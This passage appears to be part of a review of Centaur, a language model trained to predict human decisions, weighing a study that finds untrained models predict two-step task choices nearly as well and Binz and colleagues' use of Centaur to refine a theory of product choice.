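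Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether a model needs training on human choices to predict them. They took five recent language models that had no such training, gave them information about how rewards work in the two-step task, and had them predict 300 human decisions. The models' scores were close to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If models can predict these decisions about as well without that training, success at this task is little evidence that Centaur has learned how people think.

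The result needs to be replicated. It covers one task, and the researchers couldn't read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked the models for each decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They report at least one match for every decision, which is surprising because they used a setting at which language models usually give almost the same answer every time. They describe their comparison with Centaur as only rough.

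Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with the standard theory of the two-step task. In that theory, a person learns a little from each reward, works out where each ship is likely to go, and remembers the first choice until the outcome, with room for only three or four items in working memory. They credited Centaur only with keeping the information available. It does not adjust its connections during the task, and its memory has no comparable limit. Their claim that it doesn't calculate where the ships will go is less secure, because they based it on Centaur's general design. Training can produce a definite procedure that nobody put there, as it did in the small network that learned to add by using circles, so testing their claim would require looking inside Centaur.

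Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur is useful to theory because prediction can guide explanation. They illustrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what the participants were doing. In its description, people chose the product with more positive ratings and followed the best expert if there was a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this description into a formal model and scored it with a measure that penalises errors and extra parameters, so lower is better. The formal model scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices contained a pattern that the formal model had missed.

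The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the model did not. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers changed the model to assume that people weigh the number of positive ratings and the quality of the experts together, and its score improved to 71.7. The revised model is a short theory that a person can understand, and it predicts as well as Centaur.

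This is a good answer to the charge that psychologists can learn nothing from Centaur. But it is only one example, and the researchers scored the improved model on the same choices that had shown them what to fix, so it should be tested on new participants. The explanation also came from the short model, which uses ordinary psychological terms, while Centaur showed where the first version failed. Binz and colleagues seem to accept these separate roles, since they leave turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition to future research. Orr and colleagues note that an earlier version of the paper had claimed more.

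Thomas Griffiths, who helped build Centaur, takes a similar view. In a paper on symbols and neural networks, he and his colleagues write that network models will have no theoretical value unless researchers can interpret them. Binz and colleagues propose examining Centaur's internal activity for ideas about how people represent and process information, then testing those ideas in new experiments on people.
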